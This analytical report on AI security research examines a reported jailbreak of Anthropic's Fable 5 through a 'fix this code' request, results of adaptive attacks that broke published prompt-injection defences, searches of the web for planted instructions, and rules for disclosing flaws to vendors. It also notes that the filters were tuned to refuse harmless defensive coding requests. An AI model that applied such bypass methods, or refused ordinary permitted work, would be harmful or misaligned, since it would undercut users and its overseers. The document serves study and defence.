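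Moussouris called this behaviour intended. Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and check the fix. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the export controls, although she wrote that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

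David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). New Kerala (2026) reported that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, and that Sacks thought a jailbreak that let people operate one had to be serious. An official told Axios that the other models fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

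The administration had a point, because Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and a gap found within days of release suggested there might be others. Kahn (2026) also points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so an attacker could make the same innocent-sounding request.

But the two sides used different baselines. The administration compared the jailbroken Fable with a Fable whose safeguards held, while Anthropic compared it with other models that anyone could use. They would have had to choose one baseline if they had stated a threat model. For example, the attacker might be a foreign hacker who has a target's source code and an account with another AI company. This hacker gains nothing from the jailbreak if GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws.

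Now suppose the hacker wants unknown flaws in software that experts have studied for years. Mythos can find such flaws, but weaker models cannot. This hacker would gain a great deal if the prompt "fix this code" unlocked that ability. Amazon's test, as Moussouris describes it, could not show whether it did, because the researchers used vulnerabilities that were already known or that they had planted. The obvious next experiment was to make the same request about code in which Mythos finds flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

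On this evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris were probably right about the technique itself. The comparison with weaker models is the relevant one, and the administration published no competing test. Still, Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat its tests exactly.

A threat model would also have cleared up the argument over whether this was a jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, so a prompt could get past the filters without eliciting anything dangerous. Amazon's researchers had found a real inconsistency in the safeguards, but Moussouris could still be right that the request was ordinary defensive work.

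Other parts of the dispute had little to do with the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Anyone with access to Mythos would not have needed to jailbreak Fable, so fixing the jailbreak would not have ended that access.

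The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the guardrails now "trip over defensive work", much as she had predicted.

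Anthropic also published a draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks. The rating depends first on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools. A jailbreak that takes them no further always gets the lowest rating. For other jailbreaks, the rating also depends on how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily attackers could learn the technique. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output today would get the lowest rating because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

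In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities. A rating of this kind is only as good as its baseline of existing tools, and a vendor has an interest in counting as many tools as possible because that lowers the rating. This kind of rating also suits jailbreaks much better than prompt injections. If a prompt injection made an agent email someone's tax return to a stranger, it would get the lowest rating, because the agent would have shown no ability that other agents lack.

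## Comparing assumed attackers with recorded attacks

A threat model is partly a prediction about what attackers will do. In the example of the fake watch seller, the prediction is that spammers will reword their advertisements until the filter lets them through. The email provider can check this against its logs. If most spammers use stolen accounts and never reword anything, a filter that is good at catching reworded advertisements won't stop much spam.

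Outsiders seldom see a company's logs, so they have to use published incidents. For each incident, they can ask what the attacker wanted, knew, had access to and spent, and whether the threat model assumed the same. They should also ask whether anyone would have noticed and reported the kind of attack they are studying. Anyone can find instructions hidden on a public web page, but a competitor who copies a model through ordinary queries looks like an ordinary customer, and a company that finds out has little reason to announce it. A lack of reports about copied models is therefore weak evidence that nobody copies them.

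If researchers assume an attacker with more access or patience than real attackers have, companies may pay for protection against attacks that nobody attempts. If they instead assume an attacker who gives up too easily, a defence can pass its tests and then fail against a more persistent attacker. There is strong evidence that researchers have underestimated attackers when testing defences, and much weaker evidence that they have wasted effort on implausible ones.

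### Research topics and reported incidents

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared what security researchers study with publicly recorded incidents. They sorted 359 papers on AI security and safety from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (the number is 260 in their abstract). They took incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which journalists, users and researchers contribute. Of its 1,130 entries up to December 2024, about 320 involved one of 47 AI vendors in the study.

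About a quarter of the papers dealt with model extraction or model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) made up less than 10% of the incidents. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26%, system failures and limitations for 25%, misinformation for 15% and privacy for 11%. Security attacks of all kinds reach 29% only if the count includes systems that weren't capable or robust enough.

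Researchers and reporters clearly concentrate on different topics, but the percentages exaggerate the gap because many of the incidents had no attacker. For example, a chatbot can invent a court case without anyone attacking it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) treats unethical uses of AI as fundamentally different from security incidents for this reason. Hypothetically, if 40 of the 320 incidents were attacks and 10 of those were model thefts, theft would be 3% of the incidents but 25% of the attacks, about the same share as extraction and inversion have in the papers. A fairer comparison would use only the incidents that had an attacker.

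The figures also differ because they come from different sources. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the database depends on news stories and public submissions. Misinformation is easy to find because the people who spread it want attention, while a company may quietly fix a technical vulnerability or never discover the intruder. Security conferences, meanwhile, favour technical attacks, and researchers who study discrimination often publish elsewhere. The data also end in 2024, so they are a poor guide to attacks on the agents people use now.

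The low number of recorded extraction attacks doesn't show that researchers have wasted their effort on model extraction. Counting incidents ignores their size, and one stolen model could cost a company more than hundreds of offensive answers. Extraction may also be rare partly because companies already guard against it. Proofpoint's remedy, limiting the information its system gave out, is the sort of measure that would keep the count low. To show waste, someone would have to compare the cost of the research and the defences with the losses they prevented.

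### What recorded attackers did

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) looked only at security incidents. They compiled 32 from earlier reports and new cases, relying on anonymous reporting. Many happened because a company had neglected standard security and privacy practices. The researchers thought restricting access might help against direct attacks on the AI itself, but they found little scientific work on what companies should do.

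This fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers prefer methods that require few resources. Still, 32 cases are too few for reliable proportions, and they come from people who were willing to talk. Published reports also tended to leave out important details about the company and its AI application, which prevented a thorough investigation of the attackers' motives. Such records are therefore least useful for checking a threat model's assumptions about the attacker's goal.

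Larger collections exist, but few focus on security. In an update to their work, Bieringer and colleagues listed nine databases as of July 2026, the largest with more than 16,600 entries. Most relied on media articles rather than reports from the affected companies, and five of the nine also drew on research papers. Anyone checking whether criminals use an attack has to exclude the entries in which other researchers demonstrated it, or the comparison becomes circular.

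Practitioners' low concern about attacks is, on its own, poor evidence that they ignore the research. Earlier surveys had found that people who build AI systems in industry were only slightly or moderately concerned about attacks on them. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues suggested that this may be because the limited access they had found leaves less to attack. Vendors also haven't dismissed the topics that academics favour, since nearly all of those that mention model extraction in their disclosure policies accept reports of it. However, none of this proves that companies have judged the risk correctly.

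Researchers can search for prompt injection attacks directly instead of waiting for reports. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless text, which left 12,075 genuine instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two search services brought the total to 15,387.

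Prompt injection researchers usually assume an attacker who wants to steal from the user or misuse the user's accounts. Many of the people who wrote these instructions seem to have wanted to keep AI programs away. Website operators wrote 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl, people posting content such as job advertisements on someone else's platform wrote 18%, and under 2% were in comments and similar user contributions. Across all three sources, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect the site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation.

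The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing the instructions. Compliance was highest, at most 8% of trials, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models could see more of the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. But summarising is a fairly safe task, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen with an agent that can send email or delete files.

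In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google described a similar search of Common Crawl, in which its model Gemini and then human reviewers checked the matches. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep AI programs out. A small number of instructions aimed to steal data, and some would have deleted all the files on the user's computer, but these were crude, and Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to succeed. It did not find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025 but did not give the number of cases, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

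Together the two searches are good evidence that crude prompt injections are already on the public web and that skilled ones are uncommon there. The searches are not independent, because both used the Common Crawl archive and started from known phrases, so both could miss an attack with new wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and contains no private email or documents, which are the obvious places to attack a particular person. The assumption that an attacker will plant text for an agent to read is well supported, but there is little public evidence so far about how often skilled attackers do it for profit.

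### When defences meet an attacker who adapts

A company could test its spam filter by running last year's spam through it. This is a static test, because the attacks are fixed in advance. But spammers who learn how the new filter works can write messages designed to get past it, and testing the filter against them requires adaptive attacks. A static test leaves these out, so it can make the filter look more effective than it is.

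By 2020, researchers who worked on image classifiers had learned, at least in principle, to test their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers had run such tests on almost none of the defences that earlier reviewers examined in 2017, on a third in 2018 and on nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to find out whether the better tests had produced better defences.

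Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defences and reduced each one's accuracy substantially below what its designers had claimed. Most of the defences did not make the model any more robust. The designers had usually tried to adapt their attacks, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy worked against every defence, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

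The researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but did so before they knew the results, and they reported every case. They also contacted the designers of all 13. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked, which makes the finding unusually well supported. Peer-reviewed papers had given readers false confidence in these defences, as earlier papers had in the seven defences that researchers bypassed in 2018.

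### Re-tests of language-model defences

Researchers then repeated the mistake with language models. Many tested new defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. Their team, which included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

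| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding protective wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screening text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
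| Checking for injections with a hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker was assumed to know nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker was assumed to know exactly how it worked. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while one of the automated methods succeeded in 69%.

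These results show that the original tests were misleading, but not that an ordinary criminal could break the same defences, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large amount of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. The automated attacker also received a detector's confidence score after each attempt to get past it, whereas someone who plants an instruction on a web page and waits gets much less feedback. Nasr and colleagues accepted that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks, and most attacks recorded on the public web so far are of this kind.

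Other teams have found the same pattern, though sometimes with lower figures. Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences they tested in 2025, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven of the 12 defences from *The Attacker Moves Second* on small open-weight models. On one model, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

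Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases. To save money, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, all of which they had already found to be vulnerable, but ran the static attacks on 420. They also trained their own defence, which kept the success rate of adaptive attacks below 4% on average. Since so many earlier defences did well only in their designers' tests, somebody else needs to re-test this one.

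Assuming that an attacker gets only one attempt can also make a defence look better than it would be against an attacker who can keep trying. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote results for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The reported rates are lower, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others.

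By autumn 2026 the strongest models resisted known attacks very well. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that less than 1% of the attacks reused from a public contest worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, then had a group of AI agents search for new attacks across 100 invented tasks. The more capable attacking agents could reliably get models to follow planted instructions, even models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. All the models did worse as the attacking agents became more capable, so a result from one year may not hold in the next.

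The experiment probably overstates the danger to users of real products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as getting an agent that had just booked a tutoring session to record a health measurement. Using harmless goals separates a model's ability to ignore a stranger's instructions from its ability to recognise a harmful request. But an attacker who wants money would have to make harmful requests, which a real product might recognise and refuse.

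Protections outside the model may be harder to break. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defenses meant to keep a secret. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works well for a secret that the developer already knows and can search for, but it is harder to write one that determines whether an email is what the user wanted.

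Developers can instead limit an agent's actions with fixed rules that apply whatever the model has read. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, written by hand, and did not try a stronger, automatically optimised one. For most other systems of this kind, the main reported results come from fixed lists of attacks, as they did for the broken defences.

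## How often AI security papers report telling the vendor, and what conferences require

Some researchers who break an AI system tell the people responsible for it. Tramèr and colleagues did so, as did Amazon. Published counts suggest that papers on attacks against AI seldom mention telling anyone, although in many cases there was no obvious vendor to tell. Leading security conferences may now reject a paper if its authors found a vulnerability and told nobody, but it is unclear how much AI research their rules cover.

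### Counts of reported disclosure

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of software that processes text, from simple classifiers to chatbots. They found the papers by searching the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading language technology conferences, for "security" together with words such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". Sixty of the papers were from 2019 to 2023, and 20 were from 2024.

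The researchers first checked each paper for coordinated disclosure where it would normally be mentioned, such as the introduction, ethics section and footnotes. If they found nothing, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the 80 papers reported telling a vendor before publication, and 41 did not discuss ethics. A separate citation search found about 200 security papers at ACL conferences, including 70 of the 80, so the sample covers roughly a third of that work.

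In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents for penetration testing, or breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These agents attack ordinary computers and networks, so most of the audit is about using AI to attack other systems rather than about flaws in AI. One of the papers reported a new software vulnerability, and its authors told the vendor.

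Only the audit's figures on guardrails concern flaws in AI models. Nine papers described getting past a language model's safeguards so that it would carry out attacks, and none reported telling the model's provider. Another three used models chosen for their weak safeguards. Three other papers did report contacting a model provider, but about dangerous abilities the researchers had observed, not about a bypass.

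Koch and colleagues sampled 23 security papers and 19 privacy papers. Sixteen of the security papers reported notifying everyone affected. The privacy papers looked for breaches of European or Californian privacy law, mostly in apps and websites. Four of them reported telling all the responsible parties, three reported telling some, and 12 did not mention telling anyone.

| Papers | Number | Reported telling everyone affected | Do the flaws concern AI models? |
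|---|---|---|---|
| Language-technology security, 2019–2024 | 80 | 0 | Yes |
| Penetration-testing agents that bypassed guardrails, 2023–2026 | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Penetration-testing agents that found a new software vulnerability, 2023–2026 | 1 | 1 | No |
| General computer security, 2018–2025 | 23 | 16 | Mostly no |
| Privacy, 2018–2025 | 19 | 4 | Mostly no |

### What the counts support

The table may partly reflect AI researchers ignoring a duty that other security researchers accept, but its rows also count different things. Koch and colleagues included only papers that looked for vulnerabilities or privacy breaches, so nearly all of the authors had something to disclose. Even then, one of the six security papers that reported no notification explained that the latest version of the software had already fixed every vulnerability the researchers found.

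A broader sample gives a much lower figure, even for ordinary security research. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. Only 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and 839 did not discuss ethics. But most of those 839 papers offered proofs, system designs or methods for detecting vulnerabilities, and had no specific vulnerability to report. The 22% therefore does not measure how often researchers who find a vulnerability tell the vendor.

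Lent and colleagues' sample has the same problem. It includes papers that propose defences, and in many of the papers on attacks, the researchers targeted models they had trained themselves, so they had no vendor to notify. In other papers, researchers attacked BERT and RoBERTa, open-weight language models that Google and Meta released years ago. Lent and colleagues consider these models candidates for disclosure because both companies still distribute them and many people still use them. However, neither company can patch the copies already in use.

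The case for disclosure is stronger for papers that attacked models OpenAI ran on its own servers, such as GPT-3.5. Lent and colleagues found that papers on newer commercial models also did not report whether they had disclosed. This is the most worrying part of their result, but it rests on fewer papers than the overall figure. If, hypothetically, ten of the 80 papers attacked a product its vendor was still running, the relevant finding would be none out of ten.

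Finding no reports in nine papers makes it fairly safe to conclude that telling the provider about a guardrail bypass is not yet routine among people who build penetration-testing agents, but the sample is too small to show whether the practice is rare or absent. If a quarter of all researchers who bypass a model's guardrails told the provider and said so in their papers, a random sample of nine papers would still contain no such report about 8% of the time (0.75⁹). If the share were 70%, as in Koch and colleagues' security papers, a result of zero out of nine would be nearly impossible.

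Some researchers may disclose a flaw privately without saying so in their paper. Koch and colleagues thought this unlikely in their sample, because some privacy researchers did describe their disclosures and nothing suggested that others had left theirs out. The argument is weaker for language technology, because authors have little reason to mention a disclosure if reviewers in their field never ask about it. Some mention it anyway. Lent and colleagues point to a 2024 paper from outside their sample, in which Carlini and colleagues describe stealing part of a production language model. Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

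It is also unclear how many of the nine guardrail bypasses a provider would have wanted to hear about. Happe and Cito recorded whether researchers had bypassed a safeguard on purpose, not how new the method was or how well it worked. They trace the practice to the two papers that started this line of research, which used prompts worded to stop the model from refusing. They suggest that researchers now see such a bypass as a normal by-product of the work and don't think it worth reporting.

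The nine papers are good evidence that a habit of disclosure is missing, but they don't establish that nine serious vulnerabilities went unreported. For example, a model might agree to help a researcher who says the work is an authorised test on the researcher's own machines. If that is true, the model has arguably done the right thing, much as Moussouris argued about the request to "fix this code". But a criminal could make the same claim, and a provider might like to know that it works.

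The largest gap in the existing counts is that none is limited to papers on jailbreaks or prompt injections against current commercial products, which usually have an identifiable vendor that can change the model. Lent and colleagues sorted their sample into adversarial attacks, backdoors and attempts to reconstruct training data. Sri Ramulu and colleagues included the AI papers at the four security conferences but did not separate them from the rest. Researchers would learn far more by counting only papers that attack products in use, and by asking authors who did not mention disclosure whether they had told the vendor.

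The privacy papers suggest that researchers follow the disclosure customs of their own specialism more than those of the conference where they publish. The gap between 16 of 23 and 4 of 19 is too large to blame on small samples. If both groups reported disclosure at the same rate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 samples. Both groups appeared at many of the same conferences, and one of the five privacy papers from USENIX Security reported disclosure.

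The same may be true of AI researchers who submit to security conferences. But Koch and colleagues found the privacy papers by searching for two laws by name, which favoured studies of legal compliance. It is less clear in that field than in security that disclosure prevents harm.

### What security conferences required in 2026

Conferences set their rules in a call for papers, the document that invites submissions. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reviews 99 of these calls from the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention ethics, in a single sentence in 2013.

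Conferences tightened their rules after S&P accepted a paper in 2021 whose authors had submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking its developers. The authors later withdrew the paper, but the controversy helped persuade S&P and USENIX Security to set up research ethics committees in 2022. NDSS later did the same. In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper.

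The 2026 rules differ in which papers need such a section and in when researchers must tell the vendor.

| Conference | Who must include an ethics section | Rule on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Everyone | As soon as researchers find the vulnerability; reviewers may reject a paper if its authors have not disclosed before submission and do not justify the delay |
| IEEE S&P | Everyone, although the section may just say "None" | By the rebuttal deadline, unless the chairs allow longer in an exceptional case |
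| ACM CCS | Authors whose work raises ethical concerns, such as analysis of real-world vulnerabilities | No deadline of its own; gives disclosure as an example of reducing harm and follows USENIX Security's ethics policy |
| NDSS | Depends on the paper | Depends on the paper, and applies only to security vulnerabilities |

The NDSS entries are based on two comparisons of the conferences' rules, one by Koch and colleagues and one by Happe and Cito. In earlier years, NDSS asked authors who reported a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" to discuss their plan for disclosing it.

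USENIX, the association behind USENIX Security, wants early disclosure partly because attackers may discover the same vulnerability independently. Authors who want to wait must argue that the delay is better for users. They must also state whom they told and what, if anything, happened as a result. If a vulnerability affects many organisations, USENIX suggests using a coordinator such as CISA. USENIX's instructions for accepted authors also require the ethics section to appear in the published paper, so readers can see what the researchers did.

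The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) gives authors longer to tell vendors. It strongly recommends doing so before submission but requires it only by the rebuttal deadline, the last date for replying to reviewers' comments. Authors who have not told the vendor by submission must explain in the paper how they plan to do so. Reviewers can reject a paper for lack of disclosure. S&P says that telling the vendor will help protect users in nearly every case.

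Neither deadline guarantees the vendor an embargo. Authors who told the vendor by the last day of USENIX Security's second submission round, 5 February 2026, gave it at least 188 days before the conference published their paper on 12 August. But both conferences let authors post a preprint, an early version of the paper, during review. A researcher could notify a vendor on Monday, submit on Tuesday and post the preprint on Wednesday without missing either conference's disclosure deadline, although reviewers might object on ethical grounds. This matters for AI because researchers often publish attacks on language models as preprints.

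### How far the rules cover AI

None of these rules explicitly lists jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. S&P's rule covers software and hardware flaws and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems." That would include a prompt injection that steals email through a commercial assistant, but not an attack on a classifier that the researcher trained for the experiment. It is unclear whether an attack on an old open-weight model would count, because the original developer may have stopped using the model while other companies still build products on it.

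USENIX invites papers on jailbreaks and prompt injections, and its disclosure rule covers vulnerabilities in general, not just those in deployed systems. But reviewers who think a particular jailbreak gives attackers nothing new may decide there is nothing to disclose. The nine papers in Happe and Cito's audit would have broken the rule only if reviewers regarded a guardrail bypass as a vulnerability, as Happe and Cito do when they compare the papers with the conferences' requirements.

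USENIX Security and CCS are much more explicit about threat models. Both require papers on the security of machine learning to describe the attacker, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* also requires a plausible threat model that could occur in practice, and experiments that match it. It excludes papers that merely present a collection of examples or the results of trial and error. At least in principle, these requirements address many of the complaints that Gilmer, Apruzzese and their colleagues made about unrealistic attackers.

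The requirement to show that an attack is general also makes disclosure harder. CCS gives the example of an attack that works across different families of models, and an author who meets this standard will often have several vendors to tell.

Machine-learning conferences have put more emphasis on describing a paper's effects on society. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has used a submission checklist and broader-impact statements, in which authors discuss the possible consequences of their work. Some of the security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted their own conferences to adopt a similar checklist, to give authors clearer guidance and reduce rejections over formalities.

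Lent and colleagues note that authors at major language technology conferences must follow the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They found that the code offers overall guidance but cannot settle every case, and that strict ethics requirements are not the norm in the field. All 80 papers in their survey had passed peer review under these arrangements, yet about half did not discuss ethics. A general duty to behave well was evidently not enough to make authors write about disclosure. Asking a specific question, such as "Which vendors did you tell, and when?", would at least show whether an author had considered disclosure.

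### Whether documentation rules lead to mitigation

Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much. They predict that authors will satisfy most of them by describing who might suffer harm, without doing anything to prevent it. Their main evidence is their own count of the 54 papers, in which 31 acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent but only eight reported a concrete countermeasure. The countermeasures they counted were disclosing a vulnerability or bypass, withholding or restricting the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

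Papers that acknowledged misuse included concrete countermeasures more often than the others (23% compared with 4%), although a difference this size could be due to chance in so small a sample. The difference was clearer when Happe and Cito also counted general advice, such as keeping systems well secured (52% compared with 9%). Writing about a danger may prompt authors to offer some help, but it is equally possible that conscientious authors do both without prompting.

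Happe and Cito argue that having a norm does not make authors deal with harm, and they cite an earlier analysis of NeurIPS's broader-impact statements as support. USENIX's rules leave room for this outcome. They require authors to list both the harms they have mitigated and those they have not, so a paper can comply by admitting that a harm remains. Papers on penetration-testing agents often have nothing to disclose to a vendor, because most of these agents automate known attacks and find no new vulnerabilities.

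The first year of compulsory ethics sections at USENIX Security gives some support to the prediction. The conference rejected over 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because the section was missing, according to Hantke and colleagues. Checking that a section exists is easy, but it does little to show whether the authors protected anyone. Hantke and colleagues also interviewed ten senior and ten junior security researchers. Two junior researchers said they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. One senior researcher compared overly strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones.

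But more than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them think about their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference and now uses that work as a starting point for later papers. The same rule can therefore lead some authors to think carefully and others to write boilerplate. The interviews can't show how common either reaction is, because people who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed.

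Disclosure also differs from an ethics statement because the author has to contact someone. An author can describe a possible harm in general terms, but a paper that names the vendor, as USENIX requires, makes a claim that the vendor can later dispute. Interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that authors can often make up for a missing disclosure during the rebuttal. When they do, the vendor learns of the flaw before publication because a reviewer complained. Happe and Cito's prediction is therefore probably too pessimistic about disclosure, at least for papers that describe a clear vulnerability in a product.

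Reviewers still have limited means of checking. They don't know who the authors are, and S&P tells authors to leave out full CVE identifiers (the catalogue numbers of publicly known vulnerabilities) because these could reveal who they are. Ethics committees usually examine only the papers reviewers flag, and some interviewees worried that reviewers with purely technical interests would miss problems. Authors may also take a rejected paper elsewhere, and one interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

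Telling a vendor is also only the first step in mitigation. None of the security papers that Koch and colleagues sampled reported any follow-up to make sure the vendor fixed the problem, even though disclosure is well established in that field and vendors can usually write a patch. Requiring every AI researcher to notify the provider could therefore raise the reported disclosure rate a great deal but have a much smaller effect on how many flaws get fixed.

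The prediction can't be tested properly with the 54 papers Happe and Cito collected, because most predate the 2026 rules. Nineteen were preprints that their main database search had missed, and many of the others appeared at smaller conferences that the four leading ones do not control. A fair test would compare papers on similar attacks at the same conference before and after it changed its rules. It should count vendors notified and flaws fixed rather than ethics sections, which will become more common whether or not the rules protect anyone.

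Happe and Cito propose requiring authors who bypass a model's safeguards to disclose this to the provider, as they would a software vulnerability. Conferences could adopt this rule without deciding whether every jailbreak is a vulnerability. Under it, the nine papers' authors would have had to contact the provider, even if the provider already knew about the bypass or decided not to fix it.

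## Deciding whether to tell the vendor before publishing

Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system has to decide whether to tell the vendor and whether to delay publication while the vendor works on it. Telling the vendor usually takes a few hours. Delaying publication keeps users uninformed, so it needs a stronger justification. Few papers on attacks against AI report telling a vendor, and the reasons researchers give are often good reasons to publish promptly but poor reasons not to tell the vendor.

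### Attacks on models nobody uses

A researcher who trains a classifier for an experiment and then fools it has no vendor to tell. This can be more careful than attacking a real-world system. Lent and colleagues praise a 2021 study by Song and colleagues for avoiding real-world systems, so that its attacks could not harm users.

The researcher should still check whether the attack works on anything people use, because an input that fools one model often fools a similar one. If the classifier resembles a commercial spam filter, sending a few test messages to the researcher's own account may show whether the attack works on that filter too.

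Deciding whether to tell the vendor is harder when the flaw is in an old open-weight model that other companies still use. Lent and colleagues recommend at least trying to alert the provider. They point out that users can replace most language models fairly easily, but that researchers need to take more care in critical sectors such as healthcare.

Sometimes the vendor no longer exists. Lent and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from Kohno and colleagues, in which researchers find a vulnerability in a medical device implanted in many patients, and the manufacturer has gone out of business. An embargo would achieve nothing, because nobody is working on a fix. But the researchers still have to decide whether to publish, which means choosing between the patients' right to know and their peace of mind.

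### Techniques that are already known

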